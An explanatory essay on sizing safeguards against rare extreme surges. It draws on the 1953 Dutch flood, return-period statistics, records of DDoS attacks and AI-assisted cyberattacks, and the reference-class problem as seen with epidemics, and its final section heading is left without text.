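# Sizing safeguards when the historical record contains only a few extreme episodes

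## What it means to size a safeguard for rare surges

Here, a safeguard is anything people build or hold in reserve against a load that occasionally rises far above its usual level, such as a sea wall, spare computing capacity, or a team that responds to misuse of an online service. A surge is a short episode of such heavy load. Sizing a safeguard means deciding in advance how large a surge it has to withstand. Because the surges that matter most are rare, the people who decide often have only a few comparable cases on record, and the case they fear most may not be among them. Hydrologists and civil engineers have long worked on this problem, and much of its vocabulary comes from them.

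### The height of a Dutch sea wall

Early on 1 February 1953, a north-westerly gale drove the North Sea over the dikes of the south-west Netherlands. The flood killed 1,835 people and more than 72,000 were evacuated, according to the final report (1962) of the Delta Committee, an expert body that the Dutch government set up seventeen days after the flood. The committee had to say what water level the rebuilt dikes should hold back, and it used the tide gauge at Hook of Holland, on the coast near Rotterdam, as its reference point.

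Before 1953 the highest level on record there was 3.28 m above the Dutch height datum, in December 1894. The 1953 flood reached 3.85 m. Wemelsfelder, an engineer at the state water agency, recalled in *The Disaster in the Netherlands Caused by the Storm Flood* that people had for decades regarded the 1894 gale as an extremely high one. According to Voorendt (2015), in *The development of the Dutch Flood safety strategy*, an earlier committee assumed around 1920 that the largest wind-driven rise ever measured, 2.80 m, was the largest possible. It therefore arrived at a level of 3.40 m, 45 cm below the 1953 flood.

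The Delta Committee avoided the earlier mistake of treating the highest recorded level as the limit. It split the recorded 3.85 m into the ordinary tide (0.81 m) and the storm's contribution (3.04 m), and found that both could have been higher. The tide can be 0.44 m higher in that season, the storm's contribution could have peaked at high water instead of a few hours before, and a slightly different storm track would have piled up more water. Voorendt itemises these additions at 1.15 m in all, which gives 5.00 m. The committee stated that this was not a maximum either.

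The committee then had to estimate how often the water would reach 5.00 m. Between 1859 and 1958 the water at Hook of Holland had passed 2.91 m seven times, 3.00 m twice and 3.28 m once. Counting gives a rough frequency for these lower levels, but the water had never reached 5.00 m in that record, so the committee extended the curve and settled on a chance of about 1 in 10,000 a year. The Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam, which the committee had consulted, called 5 m "not entirely unacceptable" as an estimate of the level with that chance, although on the low side.

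Money entered as well. The government and the national disaster fund had spent about 1.1 billion guilders on the 1953 flood, and total damage was considerably higher. Protecting the south-west would cost 2.0 to 2.2 billion, spread over 20 to 25 years. The committee expected a flood one metre higher than that of 1953 to do many times the damage. On the other side, the alternative to closing off the sea inlets was to raise more than 1,000 km of dike, where every needless half-metre has a price. So the committee let the stakes move the answer. It kept the full 5.00 m for the coast of central Holland, where a flood would threaten some four million people. In the south-west it accepted levels about 30 cm lower, with a chance of about 1 in 4,000 a year, and on four northern islands, where it expected limited damage and no deaths, it took off at least 50 cm. (It also commissioned an economic calculation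 of the best dike height, with results too uncertain to settle the matter alone.)

The height of the wall depends on three inputs: how often surges come, how large they get, and what it costs to fail or to overbuild. A bad guess for any one of them produces a badly sized wall, even if the numbers for the other two are good.

### The terms

Severity is the size of a surge on a stated scale, here metres above the datum at one gauge. It is separate from frequency, since a coast can have many modest surges and no large ones.

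Exposure is the amount of activity that could produce a surge. On a coast, it is measured mostly in time. Wemelsfelder's first statistical study of the Hook of Holland gauge, in 1939, used 35,287 high waters from about fifty years, each of which could have been an extreme one. For an online service, exposure is better measured in users or connected devices, because their number can multiply while the number of tides per year stays nearly constant. Ten attacks among a million users is a hundred times the rate per user of ten attacks among a hundred million in the same period.

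The exceedance probability of a level is the chance that the load passes it in a stated period, usually a year. The design level is the severity that the safeguard must withstand. The height of the wall can differ from the design level. The Delta Committee required complete safety against a breach with the water at the design level, then made further allowance for waves running up the slope and for sinking ground.

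Return period and return level restate the exceedance probability in years. Suppose G(z) is the probability that the highest value in a year stays at or below z. The T-year return level, z_T, is then the level for which

G(z_T) = 1 − 1/T,

so that the chance of passing it in any one year is 1/T. T is the return period. With T = 10,000 at Hook of Holland, z_T was the committee's 5.00 m.

The tail of a probability distribution describes its rarest and largest values. Ordinary statistical models take their shape from the bulk of the data. Wyncoll points out in *In the extreme* that a model can fit the everyday values well and still be wrong about the few largest, which are the ones a sea wall is built to withstand.

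### What a "100-year event" is

The phrase "100-year flood" can lead people to expect one such event per century, evenly spaced, and to feel safe for a long while after one has struck. For that reason, hydrologists at the United States Geological Survey (USGS) have been moving towards the term "1-percent annual exceedance probability". They stress that neither term gives the number of years between floods. Some people also mistake a 1% chance in a year for a 1% chance in a century, as the hydrologist Richard Vogel describes in EARTH Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy*.

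The correct figure takes one line. A single year passes without exceeding the T-year level with probability 1 − 1/T. If the years are independent, n of them in a row do so with probability (1 − 1/T)^n. The chance of at least one exceedance in n years is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/T)^n.

Someone who builds a wall to the 100-year level and expects it to last 30 years accepts about a 26% chance (1 − 0.99^30) that it will be overtopped in that time. The table applies the formula to some of the Dutch return periods. The Delta Committee estimated that the sea had about a 1 in 300 chance of reaching the 1953 level in any given year.

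| Return period of the level | Chance of passing it in 10 years | In 30 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 300 years | 3% | 10% | 28% |
| 4,000 years | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 years | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |

The chance of an exceedance within one return period is about 63% for any long return period, not just 100 years. *Wind and Wave Extremes over the World Oceans from Very Large Ensembles* (2014) calculates this figure without assuming any particular distribution.

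Running the formula backwards often makes more sense. *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes* (2025) starts from the highest value over the whole planning horizon and how confident the designer wants to be that the safeguard will stay above it. For example, keeping the chance of an exceedance over 30 years at 10% requires designing for roughly the 285-year level.

The formula assumes that years are independent and that the annual chance of exceedance stays constant, and both assumptions can fail. In the winter of 2015–16, storms Desmond, Eva and Frank struck north-west England in quick succession. *Modelling the clustering of extreme events for short-term risk assessment* (2019) reports that, contrary to the first assumption, events of similar or greater severity regularly follow within months of a very rare one. When surges cluster like this, the return period is a poor guide to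 the weeks after one, when people most want to know whether another is coming. The annual chance can also change. If it starts at 1% and doubles every year as a service gains users, the chance of at least one exceedance is 28% after five years, slightly more than a constant 1% gives in thirty.

### Randomness and ignorance

So far we have treated the annual chance of the surge as known. Even if it were, the planner would not know whether the surge will come in the next thirty years, just as a gambler with a fair die cannot know the next throw. This is randomness (aleatory uncertainty), and no amount of study removes it. The planner is also ignorant of the chance itself (epistemic uncertainty), because nobody knows the distribution that the surges come from. More evidence reduces this ignorance.

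When the record is short, the larger problem is not knowing the true rate. In the Delta Committee's record of a hundred winters, the water had passed 3.50 m once. The natural estimate is 1 in 100 a year, but the committee noted that a true chance of 1 in 200, or of 2 in 100, could very well have produced the same record. A century of measurements hardly distinguishes between these rates, though the highest is four times the lowest. The probability of exactly one exceedance in 100 years is 37% if the annual chance is 1 in 100, 30% if it is 1 in 200, and 27% if it is 2 in 100.

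The chance of exceeding 5.00 m is much harder to estimate, because the record contains no exceedance of that level. That would happen 90% of the time if the annual chance were 1 in 1,000, and 99.9% of the time if it were 1 in 100,000. The data therefore barely help distinguish between two rates a hundredfold apart, and the estimate depends on an assumption about how the curve continues beyond the observations, such as a fitted tail. The committee drew several continuations, all of which joined acceptably with the levels below 3 m. It also found that the line shifted if the record ran from 1853 to 1952 instead of 1859 to 1958, because the earlier period replaced the floods of 1953 and 1954 with a few milder ones.

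De Valk and van den Brink (2025), in *An appraisal of the value of simulated weather data*, cite the estimate that long served as the Dutch standard for designing and testing coastal defences. Its 95% confidence interval for the 10,000-year level at Hook of Holland runs from 3.1 m to 6.9 m. The sea had already exceeded the lower end in 1894 and 1953, and the upper end is nearly two metres above the level the committee chose. Even the rarity of the 1953 flood is disputed, although people measured it. Voorendt lists annual probabilities of 1 in 222, 1 in 250, 1 in 300 and 1 in 390, and de Valk and van den Brink now put it at about 1 in 900.

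van den Brink, Können and colleagues (2004), in *Improving 10⁴-year surge level estimates*, show that this kind of doubt does shrink with more data. They estimated the 10,000-year storm surge at Hook of Holland, meaning the height of the water above the predicted tide. With 117 years of observations the 95% interval was 3.52 m wide. With 1,569 years of simulated weather it was 0.84 m wide, while the central estimate moved only from 3.78 m to 3.96 m. The North Sea had become no less random, but they knew its distribution better, at least if the simulated storms resemble real ones.

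Uncertainty also raises the probability that a planner should use. Suppose a planner's best estimate for a surge level is 1 in 10,000 a year. The planner gives that estimate an 80% chance of being right, with a 10% chance that the true probability is ten times higher and a 10% chance that it is ten times lower. Although the two errors are equally likely, the average is about 1 in 5,500 a year, because the high possibility adds far more than the low one takes away.

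Randomness and ignorance call for different responses. With randomness, the planner has to choose how much risk to accept over the life of the safeguard. Ignorance can justify a safety margin, a search for more evidence, or a design that can be enlarged later. A margin is expensive, and de Valk and van den Brink point out that choosing a sensible one requires knowing how large the uncertainty is, which is also hard to estimate reliably from short records. The Delta Committee asked its successors to keep testing the levels against new observations and to correct them where necessary.

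### Surges that are not floods

The same problem arises outside coastal flooding. A demand spike is a sudden rise in legitimate use, as when patients fill a hospital or requests to a computing service climb to many times their usual rate. A misuse wave is a burst of deliberate abuse, such as fraud or cyberattacks. The people behind it, unlike a storm, can adapt to the safeguard. A capability jump is an unusually large step in what AI systems can do. It fits the definition of a surge only loosely, because the new ability does not recede, but a safeguard sized for the previous systems can fail much as a dike sized for 1894 can.

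### The order of the work

Voorendt describes the Delta Committee's reasoning as three steps: study past water levels, estimate future ones, and weigh costs against benefits. When the record holds less than a century of tide readings, it helps to split the work into more steps and answer each question separately.

1. Assemble the record. What surges have occurred, how severe was each, and how much exposure does the record cover?
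2. Choose the comparison cases, or reference class. Which of those past surges are enough like the one ahead to count?
3. Estimate the next extreme. How far beyond the largest known case could it go, and with what probability?
4. Add outside evidence. What can simulations, physical limits, expert judgement or tests contribute that the record cannot?
5. Convert the estimate into a size. Given the cost of failing and the cost of overbuilding, which design level is worth paying for?
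6. Plan for the case where no probability deserves trust. Which size would be tolerable across the whole plausible range, and what observation should set off an enlargement?

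## Assembling the record of past surges

The Delta Committee had a century of gauge readings. Planners who face attacks, fraud or sudden demand usually have quarterly reports, press releases and incident tickets instead, which they must turn into a list of comparable surges before they can do any statistics. To do this, they must choose a severity scale, define an episode, set a threshold, merge episodes that belong together, divide by exposure, remove any trend, and mark cases that are missing or only partly measured. Each choice can distort the estimate, and most of the distortions leave signs in the data.

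Distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks are a good worked example because companies publish figures on them and the largest attacks have grown quickly. In a DDoS attack, many computers flood a target with traffic until its real users cannot get through. The attacker often uses a botnet, a large group of devices, such as home routers and Android televisions, that malware has put under one person's control. Most of the public figures come from Cloudflare, an American company whose network filters out attack traffic before it reaches customers' websites.

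### The scale

The most publicized records are in terabits per second (Tbps), or trillions of bits per second. Arora, Bohrer and colleagues, in *How Cloudflare auto-mitigated world record 3.8 Tbps DDoS attack*, compare a network link to a water pipe: if an attacker pushes in more than it can carry, legitimate and malicious data both spill at the entrance. But each packet (a small unit of data) also takes processor time, so a flood of tiny packets can exhaust a machine even when the link has spare capacity. Cloudflare therefore also measures packets per second and, for attacks on websites, requests per second.

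On 19 December 2025 the Aisuru-Kimwolf botnet began a campaign called "The Night Before Christmas". Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* counts 902 very large attacks in it, of which 384 were heavy in packets, 329 in bits and 189 in requests. A list that recorded attack size only in terabits would suit just over a third of them.

When the scale is wrong, services fail under loads that look modest on it. Pogorelec (2026), in *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity*, describes such failures in data from Netscout, a company that monitors network traffic. Firewalls ran out of resources before the links were full, and floods of billions of packets per second overwhelmed router components and cut off customers whom nobody had attacked. The scale to use is the one on which the safeguard breaks, even if that means keeping several lists. For a response team it may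 be duration, since the largest attack on record lasted 35 seconds and another in August 2026 lasted 49.7 hours. (For jumps in AI capability it is hard to find any such scale.)

### One attack or thirteen million

Cloudflare counted 34.4 million network-layer attacks (floods aimed at the network connection rather than at web pages) in 2025, up 202% from 11.4 million in 2024. But about 13.5 million of the 2025 attacks belonged to one 18-day campaign early in the year, which Cloudflare's staff noticed only while preparing a quarterly report. If the campaign counts as a single event, the rise is 83%. The smaller count is better for estimating how often somebody mounts a campaign, and the larger one for designing a filter that has to act on every burst.

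Most of these attacks are irrelevant to sizing a safeguard against extremes. Cloudflare (2026) found that 96.62% of network-layer attacks in the first half of the year stayed under 500 megabits per second, or 0.0005 terabits per second. The planner sets a threshold and keeps only the attacks above it. Choosing the exact threshold is a statistical problem that belongs with estimating the next extreme, but the person assembling the record can already spoil that estimate by being inconsistent about what counts.

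Cloudflare calls an attack "hyper-volumetric" if it exceeds 1 Tbps, a billion packets per second or a million requests per second. Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025), in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, counted 1,304 hyper-volumetric attacks from the Aisuru botnet alone in the third quarter of 2025. Cloudflare's figure for the second quarter of 2026 is 805, but it covers only attacks above 1 Tbps. Combining the two numbers in one series would show a fall that may never have happened. A sudden step in the counts when the report format changes is the usual sign of this error. Even a constant threshold becomes less extreme as attacks grow. In September 2024, 1 Tbps was more than a quarter of the size of the largest recorded attack, and fourteen months later it was about 3%.

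The next step is to merge exceedances that belong to the same episode, which statisticians call declustering. The simplest rule is to choose a gap, say seven days, and treat two exceedances as one episode unless at least that many quiet days separate them. Exceedances on days 1, 2, 4, 20 and 21 then make two episodes, and each keeps only its highest value. Merging is necessary because most estimation methods treat the entries as independent draws. The 902 attacks of the Christmas campaign came from one botnet, so they provide little more information about the next botnet than a handful would. Since the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, counting them as 902 independent cases can make an estimate look up to thirty times as precise as it is. Groups of entries with the same source, the same victims and very short gaps between them are a sign that a record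 has not been properly merged.

Too long a gap between episodes can merge separate surges into one. Aisuru's very large attacks averaged 14 a day through the third quarter of 2025, so a rule that starts a new episode only after seven quiet days may count months of activity as a single event. The alternative is to count one episode per botnet. Both rules are defensible, so it makes sense to run the analysis under each. The table groups the attacks by campaign as far as the published figures allow.

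| Episode | Attacks merged | Highest peak | World record at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | over 100 | 3.8 Tbps | yes |
| Week of Halloween 2024 | not stated | 5.6 Tbps | yes |
| January–February 2025 | 13.5 million | not stated | not stated |
| By 27 April 2025 | not stated | 6.5 Tbps | yes |
| Mid-May 2025 | 1 | 7.3 Tbps | yes |
| Several weeks to early September 2025 | hundreds | 11.5 Tbps | yes |
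| July–September 2025, Aisuru | 1,304 | 29.7 Tbps | yes |
| November 2025, Aisuru-Kimwolf | not stated | 31.4 Tbps | yes |
| From 19 December 2025, Aisuru-Kimwolf | 902 | 24 Tbps | no |

One episode per botnet would turn the last three rows into one.

Published dates and figures for these attacks need checking. October 2024, the date often given for the 3.8 Tbps attack, is when Cloudflare announced it. Cloudflare (2024) published the post on 2 October, with a summary that still gave 3.65 Tbps, and the campaign had been running since early September. The 5.6 Tbps figure comes from Cloudflare's *Record-breaking 5.6 Tbps DDoS attack and global DDoS trends for 2024 Q4*, and Yoachimik (2025), in *Defending the Internet*, gives both 6.5 and 7.3 Tbps. The source for 11.5 Tbps is *Cloudflare Mitigates Record-Breaking DDoS Attack Peaking at 11.5 Tbps* (2025), a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer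 emergency team, that relays Cloudflare's announcement. It puts the increase over the previous record at 12%, but the increase from 7.3 to 11.5 Tbps is 58%, and 12% is the increase from 6.5 to 7.3.

Sources disagree about when the largest DDoS attack happened. Cloudflare places it in November 2025, and The Hacker News (2026) treats it as separate from the Christmas campaign, but TechRadar's *The biggest DDoS attack ever has been detected* puts it in late December. Anyone who relied on TechRadar's date when compiling a record would merge the two episodes and lose the Christmas campaign's 24 Tbps peak.

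### Why a list of records is not a sample

A list of records includes only attacks larger than every earlier one, so the sizes on it always rise, even if nothing about the attacks has changed. For example, the 24 Tbps attack was larger than the 11.5 Tbps record from a few months earlier, but it appears in no list of records because it came a few weeks after a larger attack.

If n attacks come independently from one unchanging distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the latest is a record with probability 1/n. As the total grows from n₁ to n₂, the expected number of new records is therefore about ln(n₂/n₁). Cloudflare's yearly totals are roughly 13.9 million attacks for 2023, 21.3 million for 2024 and 47.1 million for 2025. Counting from 2023, the total rose during 2025 from 35.2 to 82.3 million, which gives ln(2.34), or 0.85 expected records. Including earlier years would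 lower that figure. Cloudflare announced at least five records that year. Some of these share a botnet and are not independent, but the gap is wide enough to show that the distribution of attack sizes shifted. The calculation depends on the number of attacks that set no record, so a list of records alone would not have been enough to show this.

The list also depends on who discloses. Cloudflare describes its records as the largest publicly disclosed by any company at the time. According to the security firm Secure Blink, the record before 3.8 Tbps was an attack of 3.47 Tbps on a Microsoft customer. Cloudflare's own earlier peaks were 2.5 Tbps in the third quarter of 2022 and 2.6 Tbps in the third quarter of 2023. The 2024 record was therefore 10% above Microsoft's figure and 46% above Cloudflare's previous peak. A company that sells protection has reason to publish a record attack it withstood,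 while a victim that went offline has less reason to publish and may not have been able to measure the attack.

Other companies see different attacks. Netscout recorded more than 9.1 million worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly a quarter more than a year earlier. Woollacott (2026) reports in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* that the security company Link11 found 42% fewer attacks on European organisations over the same months, along with new highs in bandwidth, packet rate and total data. Cloudflare (2026), in its third-quarter report, counted 18.2 million network-layer attacks, three times as many as a year earlier. These companies have different customers and may define an attack differently, so none of the counts represents the internet as a whole. Their disagreement over whether attacks are rising or falling suggests that each series depends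 as much on who collected it as on the threat.

### Dividing by exposure

The number of episodes rises with exposure even when the threat stays the same, so the compiler divides the count by exposure. If the count rises in proportion to the number of customers, the rate per customer stays flat, and the increase comes from having more customers rather than from a greater threat.

The natural exposure measure for the frequency of DDoS attacks is the number of possible targets under observation. Cloudflare said early in 2026 that its network protected about 20% of the web, and by October it said more than 20%. If that share is a fair measure of its customer base, new customers explain little of the tripling in network-layer attacks. But the measure is rough because it counts websites, and many of these attacks hit hosting companies and telecoms networks.

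For attack size, the relevant exposure is the number of devices that can take part. Yoachimik traced the 7.3 Tbps attack to 122,145 internet addresses, or about 60 megabits per second from each. At the same rate, a 31.4 Tbps attack would take about 525,000 addresses, well below the one to four million infected devices that Cloudflare attributes to Aisuru. The whole increase could therefore have come from a bigger botnet, with no more traffic per device. But Pogorelec reports that attackers now need fewer devices for a large attack, which would mean that traffic per device has grown too. The published figures do not settle the question, since one address can hide several devices. Any rate calculated from Cloudflare's device estimate is also uncertain by a factor of four.

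### Trend, and a forecast of 250 terabits

When surges are growing over time, the recorded size of an old one understates how large the same event would be today. The usual correction assumes that sizes multiply by a constant factor g every year, so an attack of size x from t years ago counts as x·gᵗ now. The result depends heavily on g. With g = 2.2, the 3.8 Tbps attack of September 2024 is equivalent to 9.5 Tbps in November 2025. With g = 6.1, it is equivalent to about 31 Tbps, so the trend alone would explain the whole rise between those dates.

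The record rose about eightfold in the fourteen months between those two attacks, and Cloudflare wrote that attack sizes had grown by over 700% since late 2024. A forecaster in early 2026 who mistook this for one year's growth and expected it to repeat would have projected a record of about 250 Tbps by the end of 2026. The 5.6 Tbps attack of late October 2024 is a fairer starting point for a one-year comparison. A longer comparison would include the flat stretch from 2022 to 2023.

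| Starting attack | Growth per year | Forecast for late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 Tbps, September 2024, with 14 months taken as a year | 8 | 250 Tbps |
| The same attack, adjusted to 12 months | 6.1 | 190 Tbps |
| 5.6 Tbps, late October 2024 | 5.6 | 175 Tbps |
| 2.5 Tbps, third quarter of 2022 | 2.2 | 70 Tbps |

The forecast more than triples when the starting date moves, which suggests that the trend is not steady. Neither of Cloudflare's 2026 reports, which run to the end of September, describes an attack larger than 31.4 Tbps. Unless a much larger one came to light in the autumn, every forecast in the table is too high, the first by a factor of eight.

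A planner who followed only the record attack size would have concluded that the danger had levelled off just as the number of very large attacks was multiplying. Cloudflare stopped 130 attacks above 1 Tbps in the first quarter of 2026, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. Netscout, which counts attacks above either 1 Tbps or a billion packets per second, saw nearly fourteen times as many in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier.

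Police action probably explains part of the pattern. Early in 2026 the authorities dismantled four of the largest botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, and Cloudflare suggests that the third-quarter fall may reflect this. But the takedowns also came before the sixfold rise in the second quarter, which complicates that explanation. Netscout attributes much of the first-half growth to operators linked to Aisuru, KimWolf and JackSkid and to their successors, so the operators may have continued after the takedowns. By the third quarter Cloudflare was already naming new variants. A curve fitted to the 2024 and 2025 records could not have accounted for the police operation, and the gain or loss of a single botnet is enough to change the trend.

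An error in the estimated growth rate changes how soon attacks would be expected to exceed capacity. Cloudflare gives its total network capacity as 500 Tbps, so the 31.4 Tbps attack was about 6% of that. Eightfold annual growth would have taken the record past 500 Tbps during 2027, while 2.2-fold annual growth would take until 2029. The total overstates the capacity available to absorb an attack, because it is summed over more than 330 cities and the network also carries ordinary traffic. Cloudflare spreads an attack by routing each infected device's traffic to the nearest data centre. The 7.3 Tbps attack reached 477 data centres, an average of 15 Gbps each, but nearly half of it came from Brazil and Vietnam. A botnet concentrated in one region could overload the sites there long before its traffic approached the network's total capacity.

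### Missing and cut-off cases

Some surges are missing from the record, and others are recorded at the wrong size. A victim with a 100-gigabit link cannot measure a 300-gigabit attack. The excess never reaches it, so it will log 100. The true value is censored, meaning it is known only to be 100 or more. Censoring appears in the data as several peaks at the same round number, which is the capacity of a link or the top of an instrument's range.

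The right entry for an attack known only to have exceeded 100 is "at least 100", and standard methods can use it. When the fitted distribution has density f and cumulative probability F, an attack of known size x contributes f(x) to the likelihood, which measures how well the distribution fits the data. An attack known only to have exceeded c contributes 1 − F(c), the probability of exceeding c. Entering the censored attack as exactly 100 makes the tail look too thin, and deleting it is often worse because it is one of the largest cases.

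Missing cases are harder to handle because they leave no entry to correct. In "carpet-bombing" attacks, the attacker spreads traffic over many addresses so that the flow to each can stay below the level that triggers detection. Netscout found that these attacks rose from 3.97% to 4.54% of observed attacks in a year, but those figures include only attacks that somebody detected. Logs of defensive action omit even more. Service providers filtered 23.12% of the attacks that Netscout observed in the first half of 2026, so a record built from their filtering would miss more than three-quarters of them. The compiler can at least note which kinds of attack each source can detect, and consider whether a small count results from having few sensors rather than from few attacks.

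### When reporting changes along with the threat

Misuse records depend on people noticing an incident, recognising what it was and telling somebody. This affected the figures on AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were finding far more flaws than before but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The two statements measure slightly different things, but if the second is right, by 3 November the rise had been under way for about two months and officials could not yet see it.

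Delays like this make the latest part of any record look calm. Epidemiologists correct for the same problem in disease counts by dividing recent figures by the fraction of reports that normally arrive in time. If only 40% of incidents reach the agency within a month, last month's 20 reports imply about 50 incidents. This correction works only while the delay is stable, and a wave of publicity shortens it.

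The NCSC gave no number for the rise. It relied on organisations reporting incidents and on investigators recognising "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally built by security testers for their own work that lets AI agents carry out an attack. Both reporting and recognition increase as people learn what to look for, so some of the rise may be activity that was already happening but had not been identified.

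Raw counts can mislead when they cover periods of different lengths. Suppose a privacy regulator receives 800 reports of breaches in the first 16 days of October, after receiving 200 a month in the spring. Comparing the totals gives a fourfold rise, but the daily rate rose seven and a half times, from about 6.7 reports to 50. Correcting for the length of the period makes this surge look larger, though in other cases it can make a surge look smaller.

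It would also be unclear what the 800 reports represent. Organisations report a breach when they discover it, which can be long after the break-in. If attackers compromise one supplier, many of its clients may each file a report, and a compiler should then merge those reports, as with attacks from a single botnet. Sixteen days at the height of a wave are also a poor guide to a normal October, and a tally of reports cannot show how many breaches involved AI.

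Past incidents are harder to use if the threat itself has changed. In December 2026, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argued that the progress of the most advanced AI models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". A planner can rescale old cases to account for a trend, but a break like this means that the incidents before September came from a different process, so an average over the whole year describes neither period. The break appears in the data as a lasting jump in level, whereas a single surge falls back. Using only the incidents after the break avoids mixing the two processes but leaves a few weeks of evidence. The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that their tools offered no new capability, only more speed, scale and persistence at lower cost. On that account, older incidents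 may still show how an intrusion unfolds and how much damage it does, but their frequency has become a poor guide.

### Attackers who react to the safeguard

The sea-wall method can apply the same record of past water levels to a wall of any height because raising the wall does not make storms larger. This assumption fails for attackers. As Arora and colleagues explain, somebody who wants to saturate a link has to send more than it can carry, so the size of the attack depends on the size of the defence. Suppose a company had capacity c₀ while it collected its record and is thinking of expanding to c. It needs P(X > c) for attackers who face c, but all its observations are of attackers who faced c₀.

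Attackers also change method when one stops working. One technique, the CLDAP flood, tricks badly configured company servers into sending large replies to a victim. Cloudflare saw these floods grow by 580% from the first to the second quarter of 2026 and then fall by 99.5% in the third. In the third quarter, DNS amplification, which does the same with the internet's address-lookup servers, rose by 215%, and another family of floods went from 14% of network-layer attacks to 31%. Separate records for each technique would show one threat disappearing and two others growing sharply, although the same people may be behind all three. Earlier, the attackers behind the 29.7 Tbps flood had varied the features of their packets to get past filters. When one category collapses while related ones surge, the compiler should suspect that attackers have switched techniques and check the total.

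It is unclear how much the size of attacks depends on the size of defences. A stronger safeguard may provoke larger attacks, or it may send attackers to weaker targets, so that the strong company records few large attacks while other companies are hit. In the Cloudflare series, the largest attack is a small fraction of the company's total capacity, so the series does not show attackers scaling up to match that capacity. However, they may have been aiming at one customer's connection rather than the whole network. A planner can record the capacity and filters in place at the time of each attack, and then compare the attacks before and after each change in the defence.

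## Choosing which past cases to compare with

Even with an accurate record, someone sizing a filter against the next traffic flood has to choose which past floods to compare it with. They could use every botnet campaign since 2024, only those launched from hijacked televisions, or only those that came after the police takedowns of early 2026, and each choice can give a different frequency of extreme floods. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An event belongs to many classes, the outcome is more common in some than in others, and nothing about the event determines which class is the right one.

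### Five classes for one epidemic

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The list includes Covid-19, with about 133,500 deaths as of April 2020, when the paper was written. If a hospital planner had used the list that month to estimate how likely Covid was to kill a million people, the estimate would have depended on which earlier epidemics the planner counted as comparable.

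| Class | Epidemics | Killed a million or more | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every earlier epidemic on the list | 71 | 18 | 25% |
| Those that killed over 133,500 | 28 | 18 | 64% |
| Influenza | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Those that began after 2000 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| SARS and MERS (too small for the list) | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Covid passed a million deaths before the end of 2020. That does not show which class of past epidemics was the best comparison, since an outcome with a 25% chance is no great surprise. Each class has a drawback. The ten epidemics since 2000 happened in a world with modern medicine, but most were local outbreaks of diseases such as cholera, measles and Ebola. The 28 large ones match Covid's scale, but many are plagues from before anyone knew about bacteria. SARS and MERS are the most closely related to Covid, since coronaviruses caused both, but they are only two cases.

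Narrowing a class of past cases makes its members more alike but leaves fewer of them. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that still has reliable statistics. However, there may be no single narrowest class. The class of influenza epidemics and the class of epidemics since 2000 overlap, but neither contains the other, and only two cases on the list belong to both.

### Other definitions of probability

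The reference class problem affects the frequentist definition of probability, which equates the probability of an outcome with its frequency in a class. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argues that the main alternative definitions face the same problem in other forms. If he is right, a planner can't avoid it by adopting one of them.

The classical definition of probability divides the possibilities into equally likely cases, so somebody has to decide which cases are equally likely. If every death toll between 133,500 and the world's population was equally likely in April 2020, Covid had a 99.99% chance of passing a million deaths. If each tenfold range of death tolls was equally likely, the chance was 82%. The logical definition measures how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, and the result changes with the language used to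 describe the evidence. A propensity is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, but the same set-up could be described as "a new coronavirus" or "a new coronavirus in countries that close their schools within a week".

Subjectivists treat a probability as a person's degree of belief. If they require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other, they avoid the problem but offer no guidance, because 1% and 99% are then equally acceptable answers for Covid. If they also require beliefs to match known frequencies, they have to say which class the frequencies come from. Hájek thinks the accounts that avoid the problem all leave it unclear why anybody should act on a probability.

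Hájek's remedy is to make conditional probability the basic notion. The chance of a million deaths given that the epidemic is influenza and the chance given that it began after 2000 are then separate quantities that cannot contradict each other, so there is no puzzle over which is the true probability. Hájek concedes that the planner must still decide which condition to act on.

Choosing which past cases to compare with is less of a problem for people who make many predictions. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can then reduce the problem efficiently, though the tools cannot solve it for an individual case. A company that forecasts the load of a million customers every day can check its forecasts within many overlapping groups and correct the ones that fail, which someone who builds one sea wall cannot do.

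### Outside and inside views

A forecaster who takes the outside view sets aside the details of the case and asks how similar cases turned out. The inside view starts from the mechanism of the case itself, which for Covid meant how many people each patient infects, what share of infected people die, and how governments respond.

Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team that expected to finish a school curriculum in about two years. One member knew that comparable teams had needed at least seven, and this team took eight. In 1993 Kahneman and Dan Lovallo concluded that, given equal skill, "the outside view is much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". Zach Freitas-Groff quotes them in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a survey of reference classes for disasters caused by artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking). Freitas-Groff adds that the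 best forecasters typically start from a base rate, which is how often something happened in a class of similar cases, and adjust it for the case at hand.

The inside and outside views are hard to keep apart. We need some idea of the mechanism to explain why influenza epidemics are relevant to Covid and epidemics that began in leap years are not. The Delta Committee combined the two views when it counted past water levels and then worked out, from the tide and the storm track, how much higher the 1953 flood could have risen. Cirillo and Taleb favour the outside view much more strongly. They argue that standard epidemic models, which track how people pass from susceptible to infected to recovered, should never guide precautionary decisions, because small errors in the inputs compound and the outcomes that matter are the extreme ones.

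### The dispute over the tail of epidemics

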